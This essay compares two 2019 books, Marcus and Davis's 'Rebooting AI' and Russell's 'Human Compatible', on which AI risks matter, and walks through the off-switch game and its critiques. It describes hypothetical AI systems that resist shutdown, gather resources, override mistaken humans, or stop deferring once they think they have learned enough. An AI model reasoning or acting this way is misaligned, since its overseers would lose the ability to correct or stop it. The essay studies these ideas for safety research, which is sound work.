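# Rebooting AI and Human Compatible: Marcus and Davis against Russell on which AI risk matters

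## What did the two books disagree about, and what did they share?

*Rebooting AI* and *Human Compatible*, published in September and October 2019, are books for general readers about artificial intelligence (AI) and what could go wrong with it. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *Rebooting AI*, think the danger lies in unreliable machines that do not understand the world. Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible*, thinks it lies in capable machines built or trained to pursue an objective, such as a goal, reward or score, that people specified wrongly. The books call for different research, although they start from much the same view of where the field stood in 2019.

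### The authors

Marcus came to AI from psychology and neuroscience, which he taught at New York University. He is best known as a critic of AI's leading method, but he has also run AI companies and sold one, Geometric Intelligence, to Uber in 2016. Davis, a computer scientist at the same university, specializes in common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people, time, space and cause that lets a person handle unfamiliar situations. In *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis start from the observation that AI's successes had come in closed systems with fixed rules, such as games, whereas the real world is open-ended.

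Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the field's leading textbook, used at more than 1,300 universities, with Peter Norvig. The first edition, in 1995, closed with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?", but reached no firm conclusion. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that by 2013 he had come to see this as possibly the most important question facing humanity. In a public talk in London that November, he listed five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including an asteroid strike, a cure for aging and a visit by aliens. He chose the invention of superintelligent AI because it would help people avoid the catastrophes on the list and achieve the rest, if the rest was possible.

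### AI in 2019 and the terms of the debate

Both books respond to deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. It was the leading AI method in 2019 and still is. Russell dates its breakthrough to about 2011, when it began producing dramatic advances in speech recognition, visual object recognition and machine translation. In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat two of the world's best players of the board game Go. Some experts had not expected that before 2097, if ever.

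The failures were just as easy to find. *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019), a newspaper article Marcus and Davis published the month their book appeared, describes asking Google, "Did George Washington own a computer?" Answering requires knowing when Washington lived and when the computer was invented, and comparing the dates. None of the first ten results gave the answer, and the top one was a news story about a computerized portrait of Martha Washington. A second Google tool, which searched a huge collection of books for relevant passages, returned some about Washington and others about the invention of computers, but nothing that connected the two.

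Marcus had stronger evidence from medicine than a single search engine query. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning, had predicted some years earlier that radiologists would lose their jobs within five or ten years. In an interview for The Economist's *Don't trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, Marcus said that AI had so far not replaced any of them. Deep learning is good at analyzing images, but radiologists also read patient histories and reason about how the words and the images fit together, which machines could not yet do reliably.

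AlphaGo is an example of narrow AI, a system for one kind of task. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* explains that the label came into use once people began to use "AI" for task-specific programs, such as those that read handwriting or play chess. General AI would handle the whole range of tasks that a person can, so writers often call it human-level AI. A superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he doesn't count the chess computer Deep Blue as a superintelligence because it was smart in only one domain.

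Bostrom also came up with the paperclip scenario, which has been central to much of the debate. In it, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a superintelligence, and its top goal becomes making paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Neither the programmers nor the machine is malicious. The scenario illustrates what Bostrom calls an existential risk, a threat to the long-term survival of intelligent life on Earth.

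Marcus and Davis dismiss the scenario as "dystopian speculation" extrapolated from today's mindless systems. Davis had already rejected part of Bostrom's case in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), where he disputed the claim that it would be especially difficult to make a superintelligence behave ethically. Russell disagrees, writing that if people put the wrong objective into a machine more intelligent than they are, the machine will achieve it, "and we lose."

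### What all three authors accepted

Marcus, Davis and Russell all thought that reaching human-level AI would take new ideas beyond the methods of 2019. Russell flatly rejects the idea that the field's rapid progress means machines are about to overtake people, since several breakthroughs have to come first. For Marcus and Davis, the missing pieces are the basic concepts of time, space and causality, which they think should be built into a machine from the start.

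None of the three thought human-level AI impossible. Marcus told The Economist that no physical law prevents people from building minds more powerful than anything biology has produced, but he doubted that such machines would try to get the better of anyone. Unless something fundamental changes, he said, people will stay in charge even of machines that exceed them in pure cognitive capacity. In Human Compatible, Russell tries to show that people would not necessarily stay in charge.

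They also agreed that the field was building on the wrong foundation and that more work of the same kind would not help. Marcus and Davis write that AI needs to do "something completely different" rather than get better at what it does now. They object to relying on the search for statistical patterns in data. Russell objects to what he calls the standard model, building machines that optimize a fixed objective supplied by people, and he considers it a dead end. These complaints are different but compatible. A deep-learning system fits both descriptions, since it learns to detect statistical patterns by minimizing a fixed measure of its own errors.

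Finally, Marcus, Davis and Russell all held that AI was already doing harm. Marcus and Davis's examples are mostly plain malfunctions. Tesla cars in Autopilot mode had crashed into stopped vehicles. Amazon's facial recognition system reported 28 false matches when it compared all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. A program Amazon designed to vet job applicants discriminated against women.

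Russell's main example is a system that worked as its owners intended. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media are typically designed to maximize clicks. According to Russell, such an algorithm can do better by changing users than by just learning what they like, since more predictable users are easier to supply with things they will click on, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He blames this process for a resurgence of fascism, among other things.

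That last claim goes beyond the evidence. Scott Alexander's otherwise admiring *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* cites a study in which social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and research which found that YouTube's algorithm does not naturally radicalize viewers. Alexander adds that earlier versions of the algorithm, which the research did not cover, may have been worse. Social media algorithms may still influence what people want, as Russell says, but the political consequences he lists are conjecture.

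Some of the harms fit either diagnosis. Amazon's hiring program, for example, looks like a machine with no understanding of what makes a good employee, and also like one whose objective left out fairness.

### When they expected it

The two books had little to disagree about on timing. Russell thought it "quite unlikely" that AI would reach its long-term goals in the next few years. Elsewhere in *Human Compatible* he gave a longer estimate of "say eighty years", which would put superintelligence near the end of this century. The economist Robin Hanson quotes that passage in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. Russell called his figure considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's, and he was fairly confident of "some breathing space" because several major breakthroughs were still missing. If only one were missing, he warned, superintelligence could arrive quite suddenly.

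Marcus was vaguer about timing. When The Economist asked him about a "jobapocalypse", he expected little effect on employment in the next decade and a huge one in the next century. He said in the same interview that more powerful forms of AI would eventually emerge, but he gave no date for human-level AI.

The two books disagreed about how much a distant danger should matter now. Russell recalls that on September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, then perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist alive, called the idea of power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report the next morning, went for a walk and invented the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concludes that experts' confidence that a breakthrough is far away is worth little. He adds that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found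 a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work on a solution.

Hanson finds the comparison misleading because people know what an asteroid is and what it would do, whereas Russell's readers learn only that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with them at some future time. He likens this to a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500, when it would have made sense to gather general resources and wait. He also notes that Russell is asking AI and related fields to abandon their standard approach, at great expense, decades before the event. The objection is strongest if such machines are roughly eighty years away, and weaker the sooner they appear.

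Marcus and Davis also advised caution about the distant future. In the excerpt from their book that The Economist printed, they urge AI scientists to stay far away from systems that could spiral out of control, and to pursue research on robots that design and build other robots only with extreme care and under close supervision. But they saw "few risks in the current regime" of this kind, and they concentrated on the failures of machines that people were already using.

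### One robot, two explanations

Both books use household robots as examples. Marcus and Davis use Rosie, the housekeeper in the cartoon series *The Jetsons*, and argue that nobody could trust her in a home unless she understood the basics of how the world works. Russell uses his example in talks as well as in his book. In one telling, reported in Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)*, a domestic robot looking after hungry children finds the fridge empty and then notices the family cat. Russell showed his audience the resulting headline, "Deranged Robot Cooks Kitty for Family Dinner."

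Marcus and Davis's approach would attribute this to missing common sense, though they have not said so about Russell's scenario themselves. The robot can recognize a cat and classify meat as food, but it doesn't understand what a pet is or how the children will feel when they learn what they have eaten. The instruction to feed them was fine, since any babysitter could carry it out safely using background knowledge that the robot lacked. With that knowledge, the robot could also follow a more general instruction to do no harm, because it could tell what counts as harm.

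In Russell's account, the robot might know all of this, and even predict accurately that the children will cry, and still cook the cat. Its objective includes nutrition but not the cat's value to the family, so the prediction doesn't change what it does. A better understanding of cats would only help it catch one. Russell wants a robot that is unsure what the family cares about. In the version that Northeastern University reports, it calls the mother to ask whether cat is an acceptable item on the menu.

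Russell's wording blurs the line a little. He told the audience that the trouble arises if the robot "doesn't understand the balance between nutritional value and sentimental value". Understanding that balance could mean knowing that the family strikes it, or it could mean acting on it. Marcus and Davis expect that designers who can give a robot this knowledge will be able to program it to act accordingly. Russell treats getting the robot to act on the knowledge as a separate problem, one that grows more serious as machines become more capable. Marcus does not assume that knowledge will be enough either. He told The Economist that a domestic robot will have to recognize the value of human life before it leaves the factory. That requirement would protect the children but not the cat, because it covers only human life.

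In 2019, then, the two positions were as follows.

| | Marcus and Davis | Russell |
|---|---|---|
| What fails | Machines that work in ordinary conditions and break down in unfamiliar ones | Capable machines that achieve an objective people specified wrongly |
| When | Now, wherever people rely on such machines and the stakes are high | Now on a small scale, as on social media; disastrously if superintelligence arrives, in perhaps eighty years |
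| Why | The machines detect statistical patterns but do not grasp time, space and causality | The objective leaves out something people care about, and the machine treats it as complete |
| Proposed remedy | Build in common sense and basic values, and adopt the safety practices of other branches of engineering | Build machines that are uncertain what people want, learn it from human behavior, ask first and accept being switched off |

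## Why do Marcus and Davis fear machines that understand too little?

Marcus and Davis begin with how deep-learning systems learn. A network trained on labeled photographs adjusts itself until it reliably matches certain patterns in the images with certain labels. It can use these correlations without understanding why they hold. In an interview with The Economist, Marcus gave the example of a system that recognizes an elephant by its wrinkled skin but misses the significance of the trunk. Such a system may label photographs very well, but it can't work out what would happen if someone let an angry elephant loose in Times Square, because that depends on what an animal is and what a trunk can do.

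In their newspaper article, Marcus and Davis imagine a network that can tell Siamese cats from the baseball player Derek Jeter. There are many Siamese cats but only one Jeter, so a picture of two Jeters must be fake, while a picture of two Siamese cats is unremarkable. The network cannot draw that conclusion because it does not represent that difference.

### How missing knowledge leads to accidents

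Correlations can stop holding when conditions change. Marcus told The Economist that a driverless car may work on highways and make bad decisions on a crowded city street in a snowstorm, and that a diagnosis program may do well with common diseases and miss rare ones. Developers had no sound way to predict such failures. They tested a system in a range of situations and, if it worked there, hoped it would work in others. Marcus regards "explainable AI", which gives reasons for its outputs, as a bandage on this problem. An explanation helps a programmer find a fault, but it doesn't make the system trustworthy.

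People also tend to judge these systems too generously. In *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis describe three gaps between how capable AI looks and how capable it is. The "gullibility gap" is the tendency to credit a machine with understanding when it is doing something much simpler. An unsigned review of the book on the website Prometheus Root calls this a useful concept. The "illusory progress gap" is the tendency to mistake success at a closed problem, such as chess or the quiz show Jeopardy!, for progress toward general intelligence. The "robustness gap" is the distance between a system that works some of the time and one that works nearly always. People expect to close it with a little extra effort.

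Overconfidence matters most when a system has power over people. In a talk for the website Big Think, Marcus said the issue is how much power somebody has, rather than how bright they are. He thought it risky and probably foolish to let "a glorified calculator" decide who should get a job or go to jail.

The test of Amazon's facial recognition system shows that the harm from errors depends on how the system is used. Comparing 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos takes about 13.4 million comparisons, so 28 false matches amount to roughly two errors per million. Someone sorting holiday pictures wouldn't notice so few errors. But if each match involved a different member, the system wrongly linked about one member in twenty to an arrest photo, and that error rate would be serious in a police investigation.

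A lack of understanding may not have caused those errors. Matching faces doesn't obviously require a concept of time, space or causality, and people make mistakes at it too. The car in the snowstorm fits Marcus and Davis's diagnosis better, because a driver who knows what snow does to roads and pedestrians can cope with a street unlike any they have seen.

### Common sense and good engineering

Marcus and Davis write at the end of their chapter on trust that "the cure for risky AI is better AI," in a passage quoted by a Toronto Metropolitan University library blog. They mean AI that genuinely understands the world. Until it exists, they think the only safe course is to severely restrict what AI systems may do.

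They also want AI developers to adopt the habits of other engineers, backed by laws and industry standards. One habit is to build in a safety margin. Engineers who expect an elevator to carry half a ton make sure it can carry five tons. If one error in a million seems good enough for a driverless car's pedestrian detector, its designers should aim for one in ten million. Another habit is to provide backups, as a bicycle has two brakes and the space shuttle had five identical computers. A car that relies on cameras should also have lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Developers should also include fail-safes to prevent disaster when everything else has gone wrong. Where safety is critical, as in running a power grid, they should prefer older, well-tested techniques to the newest algorithms.

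In 2019 machine learning lacked many of the safety practices used in other kinds of engineering. Marcus and Davis point out that its developers could not guarantee that a system would work within a given tolerance, as the maker of an aircraft part must. The law also required little of them. According to Marcus, driverless car companies could put almost anything on the road and face lawsuits afterward. He wanted the kind of caution that regulators apply to new drugs.

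These measures would reduce accidents whatever their cause, but they work best against broken parts and unforeseen conditions. Five identical computers protect a spacecraft if one fails, but not if there is a mistake in the instructions that all five follow, and a misspecified objective is such a mistake. An independent fail-safe would be more useful, if it still worked against a machine that could anticipate it.

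Reviewers liked the book's criticism of AI better than its proposed solution. Meyer, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, calls it a wide-ranging, readable refutation of myths about AI, but Prometheus Root says the book "strains" in its prescription. Davis's own comments partly support that complaint. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), recorded the month before the book came out, he said that researchers did not know how to give computers a basic commonsense understanding of the world, or how to represent the meaning of language. He expected these problems to take decades even after the field changed direction. Common sense was therefore still a research goal, and carmakers could not yet build it into their cars.

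### Why they set superintelligence aside

Most of the case against worrying about superintelligence comes from Davis's 2014 review of Bostrom's book on the subject. Davis objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without practical limit, and even writes equations for its growth. Davis thinks Bostrom needs these simplifications to conclude that a machine would pass quickly from human intelligence to something far beyond it. Researchers can measure a machine's speed and memory, but they don't know how either relates to intelligence. Davis adds that extra speed only saves time. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do all the same things in ten times the time.

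The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, replied in 2015. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that Bostrom offered the equations only as illustrations and that his argument would also work with many separate abilities. MIRI thinks people should worry precisely because AI could save time. Artificial scientists who thought a million times faster than human ones could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. MIRI concedes that some discoveries would still have to wait for slow physical work, such as building a particle accelerator.

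Russell also takes up the claim that intelligence has many dimensions, though he is answering Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who had called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow them to. The example is a weaker objection to Davis than to Kelly, because Davis mainly doubts how fast a machine would improve.

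Davis also denies that a big gain in intelligence must bring an equal gain in power. Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence would have the kind of advantage over people that people have over mice. Davis asks whether it might instead be like an elephant, which has a far larger brain than a mouse but doesn't dominate other animals. He told AI Impacts that if a genius from 2019 turned up in a Neolithic village, the villagers could kill him however much he knew. MIRI imagines a person who travels back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they want, and who might well come to dominate that world. Each example assumes much of its conclusion, since Davis's traveler has no equipment and MIRI's has everything. A real machine's power would depend partly on what people connected it to. Davis accepts this, and wants conventional, well-understood programs to control power grids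 and nuclear weapons.

In the same interview, Davis gave less than a one percent chance that autonomous AI will be one of humanity's major problems within two hundred years. The estimate excludes deliberate misuse, which he thought fairly likely to cause serious harm. Davis said he would be surprised by human-level AI within fifty years, but that leaves another hundred and fifty in which it might arrive. To get below one percent, he must also have been confident that people could make it safe without much trouble.

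He said that startling progress toward machine understanding would shorten his timeline and make the safety problem harder. He would be impressed by a program that could read a simple story or watch a film and answer questions about it. He would also change his mind if some types of AI system turned out to be inherently inclined to pursue purposes of their own, which he thought "wildly unlikely".

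### Would a machine that clever know better?

Marcus and Davis make a similar argument against the paperclip scenario. In his Big Think talk, Marcus describes a machine that runs out of metal and starts hunting people for the small amount in their bodies. A machine that could do this would need a great deal of common sense, so he sees no reason to suppose that it would understand nothing else. He thinks that adding a basic law against harming people would prevent the scenario. Davis goes further in the AI Impacts interview. Once a machine has common sense, he says, it will realize that there is no point in turning the world into paperclips, or in committing mass murder to fetch the milk.

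In his review, Davis gives a reason to expect a superintelligent machine to understand morality. Bostrom describes superintelligence as a master manipulator of people, and Davis argues that a manipulator who seems completely amoral will not get far. If the machine understands human morality, Davis finds it hard to see why getting it to follow that morality would be technically difficult.

Russell answers this argument as made by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who considers it impossible for a program to be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replies that the machine may understand the problems perfectly well, but they are "none of its concern" because they damage things that people value and left out of its goals. MIRI makes the same point in response to Davis, noting that a person can understand a stranger's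 motives without sharing them.

Russell's reply relies on the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Russell traces the idea to David Hume and illustrates it with a self-driving car, which will not start rejecting addresses divisible by 17 just because its driving improves.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Russell also criticizes, accepts part of this. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020), Pinker agrees that what someone wants is logically independent of how they can get it. He adds that depending on one another pushes people toward fairness, because nobody can persuade others that only his own interests count. That pressure would be weak on a machine powerful enough to do without human cooperation.

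Pinker had earlier objected that stories of machine takeover project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Russell replies that a machine doesn't need a desire to dominate, because resources and its own survival will help it achieve nearly any objective. Pinker also trusts advanced societies' safety culture to handle the risks. Russell answers that this culture, when it works, consists of people pointing out what could go wrong. Marcus and Davis say that AI largely lacks such a culture, so they could hardly share Pinker's trust.

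According to the orthogonality thesis, a brilliant machine could have a terrible goal, but the thesis doesn't cover how likely anyone is to build one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's objection concerns that likelihood. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, a response to Russell's book, argues that nobody will simply insert objectives into a generally intelligent machine. Its objectives will develop along with its other qualities as it becomes part of human society, and they will be tempered by common sense, values and social judgment, which Mitchell believes general intelligence cannot exist without. She also suspects that general intelligence depends on emotions and on biases that look irrational, though she admits she can't prove it. Even if she is right, growing up in human society doesn't guarantee good behavior, since con artists also grow up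 in it and have plenty of social judgment.

The ethicist Leslie (2019) is harsher in *Raging robots, hapless humans*, a review of *Human Compatible* in *Nature*. Leslie complains that Russell reduces intelligence to choosing effective means to a given end, and Leslie struggles to see any intelligence in a robot that roasts the family cat. Many people would call such a robot stupid, so Leslie may be right about the word. But if intelligence includes good judgment about ends, then the machines Russell fears are highly capable without being intelligent, and calling them unintelligent makes them no safer. Leslie does find the book valuable on present-day misuse, and thinks the people who most need controlling are AI's triumphalist creators.

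### How far does Davis's instruction get?

Russell's reply to Brooks refutes the claim that understanding alone will make a machine behave well. Marcus and Davis usually make the more modest claim that a machine with common sense can follow a general instruction, such as Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human being. In an endnote to *Human Compatible*, Russell objects that Asimov wrote his laws to generate plots and that they ignore probability. Almost anything a robot does carries a tiny chance of harming someone, so the law does not settle what the robot may do.

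Davis proposes a better instruction in his 2014 review. The designers choose admirable people who are dead, so the machine can't manipulate what they want, and whom it already knows about from their biographies. The designers then tell it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." Davis offers this as a minimum standard, enough to stop a superintelligence from exterminating or enslaving anyone, and he acknowledges that a machine would need very powerful understanding to follow it.

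The proposal solves part of the problem. Designers don't have to write out everything that people value or settle the disputes of moral philosophy, because the machine can consult a standard much richer than any list. It doesn't matter much which admirable people they pick, since hardly any would have approved of turning the human race into paperclips.

The proposal doesn't say how to make the machine obey. MIRI sees a problem with when to build in the rule. If programmers do it before the machine is intelligent, they have to define ideas such as a person and a preference themselves, and they may get them wrong. If they wait until the machine can interpret the rule for them, they need an earlier safeguard to ensure that it interprets the rule honestly. MIRI adds that progress in ethics is harder to check than progress in vision, and that faulty ethics may not make a machine any less powerful.

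Davis assumes that anyone who can state the rule to a machine can also get the machine to follow it. That is plausible for a program whose rules people write out, and Marcus and Davis wanted AI to make more use of explicit knowledge. The assumption is much larger for a deep-learning system, because its designers train it rather than write its behavior line by line, and then have to find out whether it follows the rule or only appears to.

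### Calculators and rabbits

Marcus was also calm because no machine had ever shown any ambition. Calculators are better than people at arithmetic, he told The Economist, but have shown "no interest whatsoever in taking over society." In his Big Think talk, he makes the same point about Go, a game of capturing territory. No machine could play it in 1970, and by 2019 the best programs beat every human player, but their desire for actual territory had not grown at all.

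Russell lists the calculator argument among those that "hardly merit refutation". He is right that it is weak. A calculator cannot make plans, so its harmlessness is no evidence about a machine that can. But Marcus qualified the argument by allowing that something fundamental might change, and a machine able to plan for itself could be such a change.

Russell was probably not thinking of Marcus. He says he had come across dozens of such arguments in articles and at conferences, and the index of *Human Compatible* lists neither Marcus nor Davis. An endnote does cite a 2018 paper by Marcus, but in support, as a catalog of deep learning's shortcomings. Russell's named opponents include Brooks, Pinker and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, all three of whom wrote advance praise for *Rebooting AI*. Davis called Russell's proposal to make machines unsure of what people want "too clever by half".

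Marcus and Davis accept that some future machines could be harmful. In *Rebooting AI* they compare robots that build other robots to invasive species, which multiply exponentially when nothing stops them. They warn that robots able to alter and improve themselves in unknown ways would expose people to unknown danger, and they see no good way to predict what would happen if robots became fully self-aware.

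In the AI Impacts interview, Davis gives rabbits in Australia as an example of an invasive species. They did their damage without being clever, and a cheap device that copied itself could do the same. He would prefer that researchers never build self-reproducing or conscious machines, and he considers himself more conservative about this than many people in AI safety, who assume that such machines are coming and try to design them safely. In 2014 he had no objection to rules that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence, though he did not expect them to affect anyone's work in the foreseeable future.

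## Why does Russell fear machines that achieve the wrong objective?

Much of what Marcus and Davis fear would go away if machines understood the world better. Russell fears machines that achieve the wrong objective, and he thinks this problem gets worse as machines improve. He traces it to how AI researchers define intelligence. In the standard model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, which people supply. They give a route planner a destination and a quantity to minimize, such as travel time. They give a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, a reward to maximize. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell points out that control theorists, statisticians and economists work the same way.

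Russell thinks the mistake was to apply a reasonable definition of human intelligence to machines. Although people are entitled to pursue their own objectives, he thinks machines should pursue people's objectives, which nobody can write down completely.

### Why better machines make it worse

In a game such as Go, the rules define winning, so the objective leaves nothing out. Outside games, the objective nearly always leaves something out. One of Russell's examples is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. If the objective covers only the climate, turning the sky orange doesn't lower the plan's score. A weak machine would never find such a plan, or could not carry it out. A stronger one can search through many more plans, and the one that scores best may well sacrifice something the objective leaves out.

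Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, recalls the stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two. A capable machine might not let us undo the objective we gave it. Whatever that objective is, the machine will probably fail to achieve it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Russell argued against Pinker that the machine also has a reason to gather resources such as money, energy and computers.

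This argument applies to machines that can plan and can act to prevent their own shutdown. A route planner also optimizes a fixed objective, but it can't resist its owner because it can only choose roads.

### How good is the social media example?

Russell's main present-day example is the social media algorithm that maximizes clicks by making its users more predictable. This example combines several claims, some better supported than others.

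Good evidence supports the claim that these algorithms pursue the wrong objective. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study of X, formerly Twitter, which found that the site's algorithm wrongly counts outrage as interest and fills people's feeds accordingly.

There is less evidence that the algorithms learn to change people. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reports that a team including Russell found that certain recommendation systems try to manipulate users' preferences, beliefs and moods. The team used a model that predicts how preferences shift, so the finding shows what an algorithm could learn to do, not what the large platforms' algorithms have done. Russell's mechanism also requires an algorithm that plans for the long term. Changing the user doesn't help an algorithm that only predicts the next click,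 but such an algorithm might still recommend extreme material because people click on it right away. Extreme feeds are therefore poor evidence that an algorithm has learned to change users.

The political consequences, which Alexander's review had already questioned, are the least certain part. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, written after the book, Russell says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism, a more cautious claim that fits the evidence better than the book's.

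### Three principles and a game

Russell would replace the standard model with three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

He defines behavior broadly. It includes choices, commands and requests, and also what people leave undone and the things and institutions they have built.

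An assistance game puts these principles into mathematical form. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who developed the idea with Russell and others, described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a two-player game in which a person and an AI system share the person's goal. The person knows the goal and the system has to learn it. The system starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for what the person might want, and updates it as the two interact. Because the person knows that the system is learning, she can also teach it.

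A machine that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to ask, wait and watch only because it may learn more. If it could never learn more, it could average over the possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed objective, and its uncertainty would not change how it behaves.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple assistance game to study shutdown. A robot with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

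In the version in *Human Compatible*, a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman named Harriet. It doesn't know the booking's value to her, U, but thinks every value from −40 to 60 is equally likely.

- If the robot books at once, the average result is 10, the middle of the range.
- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
- If it asks, Harriet says yes whenever U is positive. That happens 60 percent of the time, and U then averages 30. The rest of the time she says no and the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

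The robot does best by asking, because Harriet will stop it if the booking would be bad for her. Such bookings make up 40 percent of cases and have an average value to her of −20, so her veto raises the expected value by 0.4 × 20 = 8, from 10 to 18.

The general result, in which E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible, is

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of asking. Harriet gets U when it is positive and 0 otherwise, so in every case she does at least as well as if the robot had always acted or always switched itself off. Her average result is therefore at least as good. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, asking is strictly better.

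The result depends on several assumptions. The robot must choose whatever has the highest average payoff for Harriet. Harriet must know what the plan is worth to her and answer accordingly. Asking her must not itself reduce her payoff.

### When the robot stops asking

Suppose the robot is certain that U is 10. Harriet can't tell it anything new, so asking her is worth 10, the same as acting. If she wrongly switches it off one time in five, asking is worth only 8 on average, 2 less than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

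A robot that is still uncertain can tolerate more mistakes from Harriet. If she refuses one in five good bookings and approves one in five bad ones, the robot with the range from −40 to 60 still gets an average of 12.8 by asking, compared with 10 by acting. It should stop asking only when she is wrong more than about 31 percent of the time.

Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* how quickly that tolerance disappears as the robot grows confident. His robot believes that U lies between −10 and 90, so it is 90 percent sure that the booking is good.

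| What the robot believes about U | Value of acting at once | Value of asking if the person is never wrong | Error rate above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | about 31% |
| Anywhere from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | about 1.2% |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

People misspeak, lie and deceive themselves, so an error rate above 1.2 percent is easy to imagine. A robot that doesn't ask may be acting sensibly if it has good reason for its confidence. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people from designers' mistakes about what those people want. Neth argues that choosing the right prior is presumably as hard as writing down the right objective, and when people can make mistakes, a bad prior can lead the robot to override them.

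Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, more uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Russell also co-wrote *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which considers a case in which the person never makes a mistake. In its example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. Code written for 1.0 does little harm on 2.0, but code written for 2.0 crashes 1.0.

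If the assistant always asks, the best average result is 1. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, the average rises to 1.75. So the assistant that serves the user best sometimes denies her the chance to stop it, even though she is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues found that giving people more information, the obvious remedy, makes the assistant defer less in some cases.

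### What if the machine has learned all it can?

MIRI, the nonprofit that answered Davis in 2015, has a different objection, which it calls the problem of fully updated deference. A machine defers because people know something it doesn't, so once it has learned everything it can from them, it has no further reason to defer. If it can predict this, it may resist shutdown now so that it can finish learning and then act.

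That would be harmless if the machine had learned the right thing. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten article, Scott Alexander imagines a machine that has learned the wrong thing. It believes that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favorite color, and is uncertain only about the color. When people try to switch it off, it asks what their favorite color is, and once they answer "red", it no longer needs them.

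Russell replied to Alexander that a machine could become certain of something so wrong only if its prior assigned zero probability to the truth. With a sensible prior, it would gradually learn what people want, and would act cautiously and ask permission in the meantime. A small error would also matter little. If the machine's final model of human preferences gave people 99.9 percent of the possible benefit, they would probably still be far better off than without its help.

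Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, answered that a machine stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write would settle on something far from human values. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong picture of human preferences that nobody can correct.

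The off-switch game supports MIRI on part of this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they made the person's decision the robot's only source of information. With another source, they write, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. If the hotel robot could discover U in some other way, it would get 18 without giving Harriet a veto. It would get the same by asking a Harriet who is never wrong, but only 12.8 by asking one who errs one time in five.

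Safety then depends on whether the machine learns the right thing. Russell can still argue that his approach makes the task easier. He compares it to writing down a method for finding square roots instead of guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he doesn't think anyone has one yet.

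### Why not build a better switch?

Davis thinks the solution is mostly hardware. In his 2014 review, he says that any machine with a tendency toward self-preservation should have an off switch it cannot block, and that this is "very easily done" because people build the machine. They can put a device inside the robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal.

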